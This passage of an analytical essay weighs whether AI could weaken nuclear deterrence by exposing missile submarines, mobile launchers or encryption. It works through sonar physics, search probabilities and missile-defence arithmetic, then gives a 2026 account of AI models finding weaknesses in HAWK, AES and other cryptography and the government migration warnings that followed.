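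If better signal processing lowers the detection threshold by 6 decibels, the maximum loss at which the sound can still be detected rises to 66 decibels, and the range doubles to about 2,000 metres. If the surface and seabed, or layers of water, trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways (cylindrical spreading), the loss grows as 10 log₁₀ *r*, and the same 6 decibels multiply the range by 10^0.6, or about four. Both results ignore absorption, the slow conversion of sound into heat, which would reduce the gain at long range.

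Six decibels would be a valuable improvement. A navy would need about four times as many hydrophones to get it from hardware, even if they worked together perfectly. A detector that adds up sound energy would have to listen for about sixteen times as long to get the same improvement. Stefanick notes that longer arrays are awkward to carry or tow, that the tactical situation may change during a long wait, and that the ocean scrambles sound in ways that limit the benefit of both longer arrays and longer listening.

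But the gain disappears if the submarine becomes 6 decibels quieter or the sea becomes 6 decibels noisier. Stefanick thinks passive detection ranges are shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which would be hard to explain if either crew could easily hear the other. Warmer water may also help submarines hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming shortens detection ranges in most of the sea areas it modelled.

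AI could make the most difference to the detection threshold. A sonar searching a large area makes thousands to millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If it makes a million and mistakes another sound for a submarine once in ten thousand, its operators get 100 false alarms an hour. To reduce them, the operators must make the system less sensitive, so it misses faint submarines. A program that could reliably tell the sound of a fishing boat from that of a submarine's reactor pump would let them raise the sensitivity again.

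No AI can beat the best possible detector for a signal of known shape in purely random noise, which engineers worked out in the 1940s. Real ocean noise is more complicated, and a listener rarely knows exactly what a foreign submarine will sound like, so AI has some room to improve on existing methods. But to extend detection range from 10 kilometres to 1,000, it would have to detect signals 100 times weaker (20 decibels) if sound spreads cylindrically, or 10,000 times weaker (40 decibels) if it spreads spherically.

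### Finding a whole fleet

Stefanick estimates that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Searching an area that large for a moving target is slow, because the target can move into water that the searcher has already covered. If a team of drones has time to sweep the whole area *c* times, its chance of passing within range of a randomly moving submarine is about 1 − e^(−*c*), so it needs three full sweeps to reach 95 percent.

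The table applies this to an area of 20 million square kilometres, with drones travelling at 10 knots. It assumes, in the searcher's favour, that the sensors detect every submarine within range and never raise a false alarm.

| Detection range | Fixed sensors needed to cover the area | Time for 100 drones to have a 95 percent chance of finding one boat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | About 64,000 | 67 days |
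| 20 km | About 16,000 | 34 days |
| 40 km | About 4,000 | 17 days |

The 6-decibel improvement therefore saves a great deal of equipment and time, but searching for a single boat still takes weeks. An attacker who wants to disarm a rival has to find all of the rival's boats. If each boat is found independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding all *n* is *p*^*n*. For a 90 percent chance of finding all four boats in a fleet, *p* has to be 0.9^(1/4), or about 0.974. For eight boats, it has to be about 0.987. The attacker must also trail the boats it finds early while it looks for the others.

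These figures hold only if the chance of finding each submarine is independent of whether the others are found. A new method that could expose every boat of a class at once might have a 90 percent chance of finding all four, compared with 66 percent for four independent searches that each have a 90 percent chance of success.

*n* varies too. Britain and France each normally keep only one missile submarine on patrol, so for them *p*^*n* is just *p*. Similarly, according to Asia Times, China could lose an entire leg of its nuclear forces if it had only one boat at sea. Russia and China compensate by keeping their boats in defended home waters, known as bastions, where aircraft, surface ships, mines and attack submarines can threaten a hunter. A study that finds American submarines safe because the ocean is huge doesn't necessarily apply to countries that rely on a small, guarded sea.

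### Magnets, cables, satellites and lasers

David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's in London, argues that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. He expects AI to combine data from many new kinds of sensor into one picture. Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). He examined the technologies most often mentioned in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

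Technical studies disagree about quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields very precisely. Stupples writes that they could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez's summary of the research for a seminar, lists quantum sensors among the technologies that don't address what currently limits detection. Basic physics supports Sanchez's view. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so it is 27,000 times fainter at 30 kilometres than at one. A better magnetometer can detect such a faint field, but it also picks up natural magnetic changes from waves, rocks and the upper atmosphere, which don't weaken as the submarine gets farther away.

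Despite these difficulties, China is trying to detect submarines. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) cites a Chinese test of a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. Horowitz adds that tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network of them in places like the Taiwan Strait. Such a network could be worthwhile in a strait, but covering the Pacific at the same density would be a much larger project.

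Sanchez says much the same about advanced acoustic sensors as about quantum ones. A good hydrophone can already pick up the ocean's background noise, so a more sensitive one mostly measures that noise more accurately. It changes neither the source level nor the noise level in the sonar equation. Stupples is more hopeful about distributed acoustic sensing, which detects tiny strains in the glass fibres of ordinary internet cables and could turn a cable across an ocean into one long microphone. That might add array gain, but only if sound from the submarine stays coherent along the cable, which it tends not to do over long distances.

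Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Stefanick says it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But the sound has to travel both ways, so under spherical spreading a 6-decibel gain extends the range by only about 40 percent. The pulses also warn the submarine from much farther away than the sonar can detect it. Cheap drones could make this early warning less useful, because a navy may not mind revealing the position of a machine it can easily replace, and a submarine can't easily steer away from hundreds of them.

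Sanchez objects that satellites and laser detection would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Airborne lasers (LiDAR) can scan wide areas, but CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* puts their present limit at a depth of 200 metres, while noting that some people project 500. Going from 200 to 500 metres adds 600 metres to the light's round trip. If even very clear water removes 4 percent of the light per metre, only about one part in 40 billion of it would remain after that extra distance. Stefanick accepts that radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the surface, but finds no evidence that they can reliably search for one that is deep and slow.

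Sanchez calls the likely gains from applying AI to passive sonar "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", based on what algorithms have achieved in the unclassified literature. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during the Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2026, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). The trial is some evidence that the software is ready to use at sea, but we would need detection ranges against a quiet submarine to know how much it helps. Navies have good reasons to keep those ranges secret, and the Cold War record suggests that they can do so for a long time.

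Another weakness of Sanchez's method is that it mostly judges the technologies one at a time. Stupples relies on combining them, and weak clues can add up quickly. If a submarine is equally likely to be in any of a million patches covering 20 million square kilometres, a clue that is ten times more likely when the submarine is in a given patch raises the chance for that patch from one in a million to about one in 100,000. Three such clues raise it to about one in a thousand, and six to about even. But the clues have to be independent and concern the same patch at nearly the same time, and somebody has to combine them.

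### Joining the sensors together

Stupples imagines swarms of hundreds of vessels that use satellites, lasers or sound to share what they find. Communicating is much easier on the surface than below it, because seawater blocks most radio waves and light within a short distance. Underwater machines mostly have to use sound, which carries little data.

A drone towing 100 hydrophones, each recording a thousand 16-bit samples a second, would collect 1.6 million bits every second. One second of recording would take almost 27 minutes to send over a sound link that carries a thousand bits a second. The drone could surface and send the data by satellite, but it would have to stop listening at depth and might reveal itself.

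*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings study by Bruce Jones and David Victor, concludes that the AI revolution is real but that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks that automatically pass targets between sensors and weapons, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones also told Newsweek that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with a distant underwater drone. The Newsweek article, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), reports that America's Orca, a very large underwater drone, is about five years late.

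I trust the communication argument more than the argument from delays, because Orca's troubles may reflect poor management, which another country could avoid. But AI can weaken the communication argument too, by reducing the amount of data a drone has to send. If the drone itself can recognise a submarine, it needs to send only a position, a heading and a level of confidence, which would fit in a few hundred bits. The drone would then have to be reliable enough to decide alone, with limited power and nobody to check its false alarms.

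The sceptical studies are also not fully independent, because Stefanick and Jones belong to the same Brookings research centre. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. Sanchez works elsewhere and did his own order-of-magnitude calculations, so his similar conclusion is stronger evidence.

### Claims from China

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system that hunts submarines by combining data from sonar buoys and hydrophones with measurements of water temperature and salinity. Chen reported the study in the South China Morning Post (*AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*) as a sign that the era of "invisible" submarines was ending. DW discussed whether the system was a real threat or a bluff in *Could Chinese AI threaten Western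 submarines?* (2025).

The 5 percent figure comes from computer simulations in which the system located its target about 95 percent of the time, according to DW. The simulated submarine could zigzag and use decoys, so the test wasn't trivial. But the result depends on assumptions about the submarine's noise, the water and the number of sensors nearby. Even if every navy accepted the 95 percent figure and it applied anywhere in the ocean, the chance of finding all four boats in a fleet of four would be about 81 percent, and all eight in a fleet of eight about 66 percent, assuming each detection was independent.

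Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal replied in October 2025 for RUSI, a British defence institute. According to Asia Times, they argued that such a low survival rate would require many layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how particular submarines sound. They found no proof that China had developed and tested the necessary sensors, processing centres and underwater communications to that standard. But they took the intention seriously, since China clearly wants to keep foreign submarines out of nearby seas. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* also warns that publications sympathetic to Beijing regularly promote unverified claims of technical progress.

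Horowitz told the congressional commission that AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult. He said China's planned network of sensors, from the seabed to space, was still in research and prototyping, but described breakthroughs as "possible if not plausible". He was more worried about the waters inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China can lay sensors there close to its coast, and it may accept imperfect equipment sooner than the United States would.

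This distinction helps reconcile the two sides of the debate. The submarines that would operate near Taiwan are mainly attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. American missile submarines do not need to go there. Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026) finds that China's ability to hunt submarines is improving near home but is far more limited beyond the island chain. The Hoover Institution's *Submarines* takes a position between Stupples and Sanchez, and suggests that new technologies might change submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s. A forecast that China will make the South China Sea dangerous for submarines could come true without any change in the American second-strike capability. Better Chinese detection there could even make China's own missile submarines safer by exposing the American submarines that try to follow them.

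Stefanick makes that last argument more generally. New sensors are easier to install, maintain and protect near home than in a distant ocean, so he expects them to help navies guard their own missile submarines before they help navies find a rival's. He also thinks that noise, jamming and decoys will always limit what sensors and algorithms can learn about a submarine. For both reasons, he expects the submarines of all three large nuclear powers to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

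### Other ways to disarm a rival

A country can also hide nuclear missiles on land by moving them around on trucks. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing were making such forces much easier to destroy than during the Cold War. AI strengthens their case, since it can search satellite and drone images faster than any team of analysts. The sensors can also send their data by radio, which avoids the main problem with searching underwater.

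A truck can move after somebody photographs it, though. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be up to 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to the weapons, and hit them while the defender tried to hide them. Continuous tracking and weapons that can change course would make this easier. If AI upsets a nuclear balance by locating weapons, I expect it to happen on land first, and to hurt countries with few or no missile submarines.

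An attacker could also let some missiles survive and shoot them down after launch. Missile defence against a large nuclear power has long looked hopeless, partly because interceptors cost so much. If robots and AI did most of the work of making interceptors, from mining the metal to assembling the rocket, the price might fall enough for a rich state to buy thousands.

Suppose one surviving submarine launches 16 missiles with four warheads each. The defender fires four interceptors at each of the 64 warheads, and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of success. Each warhead then has a 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent, chance of getting through, and the defender has about a 90 percent chance of stopping all 64. The 256 interceptors would cost $12.8 billion at an assumed $50 million each.

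Such a defence would also make the submarine hunt easier. An attacker that can cope with one surviving boat needs to find only three of the four. A 90 percent chance of doing so requires a *p* of about 0.86, compared with 0.974 for finding all four. A forecaster who studies submarine detection and missile defence separately could conclude that neither threatens the balance and miss that the two together might.

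If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender needs ten times as many interceptors, which cancels a tenfold fall in their price. The same automated factories could also make missiles and decoys cheaper for the attacker. Interceptors don't fail independently either, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool others of the same design. Cheap labour helps the defender only if it reduces the cost of stopping a warhead faster than the cost of adding one.

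Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined several of these routes in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and concluded that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying or stopping every weapon, without being able to rehearse the whole attack. The defender can keep the outcome in doubt by responding to better sensors with decoys, more mobile weapons or a larger arsenal.

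This seems right for a government choosing between attack and peace. Even a 99 percent chance of success leaves a 1 percent chance of losing several cities, and hardly any political aim is worth that. The argument is less reassuring in a crisis where leaders believe the other side is about to strike. They would compare a small risk of retaliation with what looks like a large risk of being hit first, and a partly successful attack might seem better than waiting.

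### What a nervous state might do

AI can make the balance more dangerous even if attackers never find a submarine. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its early warning, let local commanders launch, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay at sea for years. A government that trusts its submarines can keep slower, human procedures.

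Horowitz's examples fit the pattern loosely. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, while senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation relatively attractive. But these countries differ in many other ways, and Horowitz says the relationship still has to be tested against evidence in the years ahead. Militaries also like to control their most destructive weapons, and even a frightened government may not trust a machine with them.

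If he is right, a government that believed the 5 percent survival figure might automate its warning system. A false alarm could then start a war that submarine-hunting technology itself would not have caused. Sceptical technical studies could reduce this danger, but only if the governments with the most vulnerable forces find them convincing.

### Would faster science change the answer?

Pruet and colleagues were worried about AI speeding up science in general, which a study of particular technologies only partly addresses. Sanchez dismisses quantum sensors because he thinks they solve the wrong problem, and faster progress on them would not change that. His dismissal of satellites and lasers depends on how much progress is plausible in the foreseeable future, and there would be much more if AI did thirty years of research in ten.

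Stefanick's argument about home waters also assumes that sensors and data processing will improve in parallel on both sides. If science sped up in only one country, that country might learn to find its rival's submarines before the rival learned to protect them. His twenty-year forecast therefore depends partly on who will have the best AI, which can't be predicted from a study of sonar.

Submarines might also become detectable by a method that nobody has listed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to a shift caused by a familiar technology and, independently, a 5 percent chance to one caused by something unforeseen. A convincing study might cut the 10 percent to 2, which would reduce the total from about 14.5 percent to about 7. Most of the remaining risk would come from the unforeseen method, and faster science would probably raise that part most. An Australian study tried to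 address this problem by looking at broad areas of science instead of particular devices.

Another approach is to calculate what a perfect sensor could detect. A submarine's reactor gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unimpeded, so quieting the submarine can't hide them. But they pass through detectors just as easily. By a rough calculation, a detector containing a thousand tonnes of liquid would register only about one a day from a submarine reactor 10 kilometres away. At that distance, the only way to register more is to use a much bigger detector, since better electronics wouldn't help. Forecasters could use similar calculations for sound, magnetism, heat and light to work out which of today's limits on detection AI could remove.

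Enough sensors could expose submarines even if the range of each sensor could never be improved. If a sensor can hear a quiet submarine at 2 kilometres, covering 20 million square kilometres takes about 1.6 million sensors, which would cost $1.6 trillion at $1 million each. At a range of 20 kilometres, it takes about 16,000 sensors, which would cost $16 billion. These figures exclude the cost of maintaining the sensors, connecting them and replacing the ones the other side destroys. AI could extend the range a little through better software and make the sensors much cheaper through automated factories. Neither change would need a discovery in physics, so a forecaster should track the price of a working sensor as closely as its sensitivity.

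## Cryptography in 2026, a case that has partly happened

Physics limits how far away a sensor can detect a submarine, and engineers can calculate some of those limits. Nobody can calculate similar limits on breaking encryption, because it relies on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In 2026, AI models at two companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had used those weaknesses to read a message, so forecasters can already compare the warnings with part of the outcome.

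### Trust built on failed attacks

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, a method based on multiplying two large primes. Many websites now use methods based on elliptic curves instead, which give similar protection with much shorter keys.

A proof that no fast method of factoring exists would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. No one has such a proof, so cryptographers publish a scheme, invite everyone to attack it, and trust it more each year the attacks fail.

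That trust should depend on how much work has gone into the attacks. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Govind Pimpale notes that the main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, and infers that the field has a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work. If 300 people study a branch for 20 years, they put in 6,000 years of work. Ten thousand AI agents, each as productive as one of those researchers, would match that in about seven months. Such a workforce may not exist yet, but it could make a scheme's age a poor measure of how thoroughly the scheme has been tested.

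New cryptographic schemes fail fairly often anyway. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum method, with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. It had already passed the early rounds of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, seems safer than public-key encryption. Designers can scramble data in many ways, and an attack that breaks one of them probably won't break the rest. Public-key encryption needs highly structured mathematics, and researchers know only a few suitable kinds. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, "Minicrypt", in which symmetric encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible, and nobody has proved that we don't live in it.

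### The 129-digit challenge

In August 1977 *Scientific American* published a challenge with a $100 prize for decrypting a message, which required factoring a 129-digit number now called RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994, after about eight months of work on some 1,600 computers that volunteers contributed over the internet.

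People usually tell this as a story about unforeseen progress, but most of the error was there from the start. In February 1978 the inventors published a paper with a formula for the fastest factoring method they then knew. The number of steps needed to factor *n* was about

exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*))

For RSA-129, this formula gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 20,000 years for a computer that does a million steps a second. Choosing a better method had therefore cut the estimate by a factor of about two trillion within six months. The team that factored RSA-129 in 1994 needed the equivalent of about 5,000 years on a computer doing a million instructions a second. The agreement is partly luck, since a step is not quite an instruction, but the formula came far closer than the famous estimate.

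The formula could not predict that 1,600 computers would share the job or that Carl Pomerance would devise a better factoring method in 1981. An estimate of the years until a code breaks combines guesses about the attacker's method, the speed of the computers and how many of them the attacker can use. The last two change fairly smoothly, but a new method can suddenly make the whole estimate worthless.

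### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca gave planners a simple way to decide when to start replacing their codes. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration to new codes will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old ones. The data are exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an organisation's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 7, and a break is 15 years away. Since 10 + 7 = 17, the organisation is two years late. Messages sent more than 5 years from now must stay secret until after the break. An adversary who records messages sent in the last two years of the migration could therefore read them while they still need to be secret. Finishing the migration two years earlier would solve the problem.

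If the break is only 5 years away, the shortfall grows from 2 years to 12. Even an instant migration would not be enough, because messages must stay secret for 10 years. An adversary who has been recording traffic could eventually read messages from the past 5 years while they still need to be secret. During years 5 to 7, the adversary could also read new messages as they are sent. Migrating sooner would still protect everything sent after the switch, but not messages already copied.

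Digital signatures prove who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. For signatures, *x* mostly doesn't matter, because a forger has to break the code while people still accept it. Planners therefore mainly need to compare *y* with *z*.

Many planners took *z* from surveys of experts on quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery could break a code without one, so *z* should be the time until whichever comes first. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a suitable quantum computer will exist within 17 years and, independently, a 20 percent chance of a mathematical break in that time, the total risk is 44 percent. The mathematical risk is also harder to monitor. A quantum computer would be a large machine that needs many suppliers, whereas a few people could keep a new method secret, so *z* could be zero without the planners knowing.

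### July to October: young schemes and old conjectures

On 20 July 2026, researchers from several universities and the AI company Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, 191 tasks that measure how well AI models attack cryptography. Five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quoted the researchers' warning that such attacks "may soon match, and in places exceed, the published state of the art".

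Eight days later Anthropic announced a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

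The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK. Doubling the keys would restore the security, but the scheme would lose much of what made it attractive.

The same model improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical and doesn't apply to full AES. In Anthropic's first runs, the model stopped early and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher insisted on new ideas. Human experts may also avoid problems that are considered impossible. If so, a cipher's long record without a successful attack is partly due to people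 not trying.

In August, other researchers published an attack on McEliece, a post-quantum scheme that had survived for nearly 50 years. They estimated that finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security thresholds require, and they acknowledged help from AI in their proof. This was more worrying evidence about well-tested schemes than the HAWK result, though the estimates were preliminary.

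On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two old hypotheses from the theory of computing rather than cryptography. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The first hypothesis concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It held that the number of steps must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The second concerned finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network, for which the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

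Neither method would save much time in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent by 0.0008 removes less than 2 percent of the steps, and overheads could easily add more than that. But computer scientists had used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion.

On 26 October OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. It held that the number of steps any method needs grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and a computer checked the proof. Anthropic reported that its own model had found the central algorithm ten days earlier without human input.

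No widely used encryption depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 1978 formula for the time needed to factor a number also grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of digits, and RSA remained usable for decades because people chose longer keys. P versus NP is still open. But the refutation did weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because able people have failed to solve it quickly, since that was the main reason to believe the hypothesis.

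### November and December: codes in use

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Such keys were already obsolete, and NIST had barred US agencies from signing new documents with them after 2013, so the main danger was to old equipment that nobody had updated.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about structured lattices. These lattices have extra regularity, which keeps the keys small. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography.

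The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, while a quasi-polynomial such as *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰. The theoretical improvement is enormous, but 10³⁰ steps would still be too many to carry out. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judged that the actual attack would need quantum resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems, and that it doesn't improve on the known attacks that use ordinary computers. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack breaks neither standard, but expects it to improve.

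The US warnings came two days later, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning from NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

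On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their migration, starting with the systems at highest risk.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

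### What the announcements did and did not cover

News coverage often mixed up the lattice papers with the undisclosed weaknesses, partly because the announcements came within a week.

| Subject | What the public knows | What it concerns | Assessment in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice papers of 30 November | The full papers | Some structured-lattice problems, if attackers had very powerful quantum computers | NIST remains confident in its standards |
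| Weaknesses disclosed to the US government | That they exist, but not which algorithms or methods | Some cryptography in use now | Real, but no immediate and widespread threat |
| Post-quantum standards | The full specifications | The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves | The undisclosed weaknesses do not affect them, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to refer only to the lattice papers. The clearest assurance about the undisclosed weaknesses comes from the two companies, and a British official supports it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre, which NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said it posed no immediate threat. The centre also said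 the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use.

Soghoian collects several outsiders' guesses about which algorithms these are, and most name elliptic curves. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred this from the methods that NSA advised operators to replace. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are at risk. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. None of this is confirmation. Which algorithms are at risk hardly matters for most organisations, because they have to replace both elliptic curves and RSA anyway.

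Anthropic also said it was "somewhat less confident" over the long run in the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Organisations are therefore moving from mathematics with a known but secret problem to mathematics that Anthropic has studied and now trusts slightly less. The move is still sensible, because the worry about the new mathematics depends on a powerful quantum computer, while the problem with the old mathematics apparently doesn't.

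They can also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST's October guidance confirmed a route to official certification for such hybrids. If each method had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the combination would have a 1 percent chance. AI makes independence harder to assume, because a model good enough to break one method may also be good at breaking the other.

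### Who had warned, and when

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could threaten both traditional and post-quantum encryption, but they did not say when. They were particularly concerned about AI's growing ability in mathematics.

In July Anthropic warned that many ciphers might have weaknesses that language models would "soon" be able to find. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world consequences. On 9 September Pimpale argued that AI might break public-key encryption altogether. Attacks on ciphers are good training material for AI because anyone can check whether an attack recovers the key, and trainers can create easier versions of a cipher for the model to practise on. Pimpale thought AI had "a real shot" but gave no year or probability.

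In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries did give a rough timeframe, warning that AI models capable of causing havoc in cyberspace were "months away", according to CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. The warning was about cyber capabilities in general rather than new mathematics, so it was at best a loose forecast of what happened in December.

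These warnings had the mechanism right, and Pimpale also correctly expected secrecy, suggesting that a laboratory that broke public-key encryption might have to keep quiet about it. Three months later Soghoian wrote that, as far as he understood, the people who knew about the weaknesses were sworn to secrecy. But the warnings gave no dates or probabilities, so we can't say how good they were as forecasts, since "soon" would have fitted a discovery in 2026 or in 2029.

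Governments set their timetable mainly in response to a different threat, quantum computers. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the White House ordered a faster migration on 23 June because these might eventually break current encryption. NIST published its final timetable on 27 October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), and promised a stricter one 37 days later.

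| Announced | By | Date for leaving the old codes |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | US government | 2035 |
| 23 June | White House | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys and end of 2031 for signatures, in the most important systems |
| 27 October | NIST | Advises against RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbids them after 2035 |
| 3 December | NIST | Earlier dates to follow soon |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, for their own systems |

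The June dates come from Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Preparing for quantum computers also turned out to help against AI, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. This was partly luck, since years of preparation would have moved everyone towards vulnerable cryptography if the undisclosed weaknesses had been in lattices.

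### What an outsider could have concluded

By the end of July, it was public knowledge that AI models were breaking full-strength schemes on a public benchmark and had found a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. Anthropic also wrote that its models had gone from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding such flaws in a single year. But HAWK was new, and new schemes often fail, so it would have been reasonable to think that RSA and elliptic curves, which people had studied for decades, were much safer.

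The October results filled part of that gap by showing AI overturning long-held expert beliefs, though they had no direct bearing on codes. Somebody who followed only cryptography might have missed their importance, while many who followed only mathematics might not have known about HAWK. General measures of AI research ability had also been rising all year.

Suppose that in June a forecaster gave a 2 percent chance that an AI company would report a weakness in widely used cryptography by the end of the year. If the July results were five times as likely if such a report was coming as if it wasn't, the estimate should have risen to about 9 percent. If the October results were three times as likely by the same comparison, it should then have reached about 23 percent. These ratios are invented, and it is easy to choose high ones in hindsight, but they suggest that the public evidence justified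 serious concern by October without making the December announcement probable.

The warning time was short. In July Anthropic described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found. If that was accurate, it found the more serious weaknesses within the 18 weeks before the government's announcement. Pimpale cites a NIST estimate that organisations have historically needed 10 to 20 years to adopt a new algorithm. An organisation that began migrating only after the July results had almost no chance of finishing in time.

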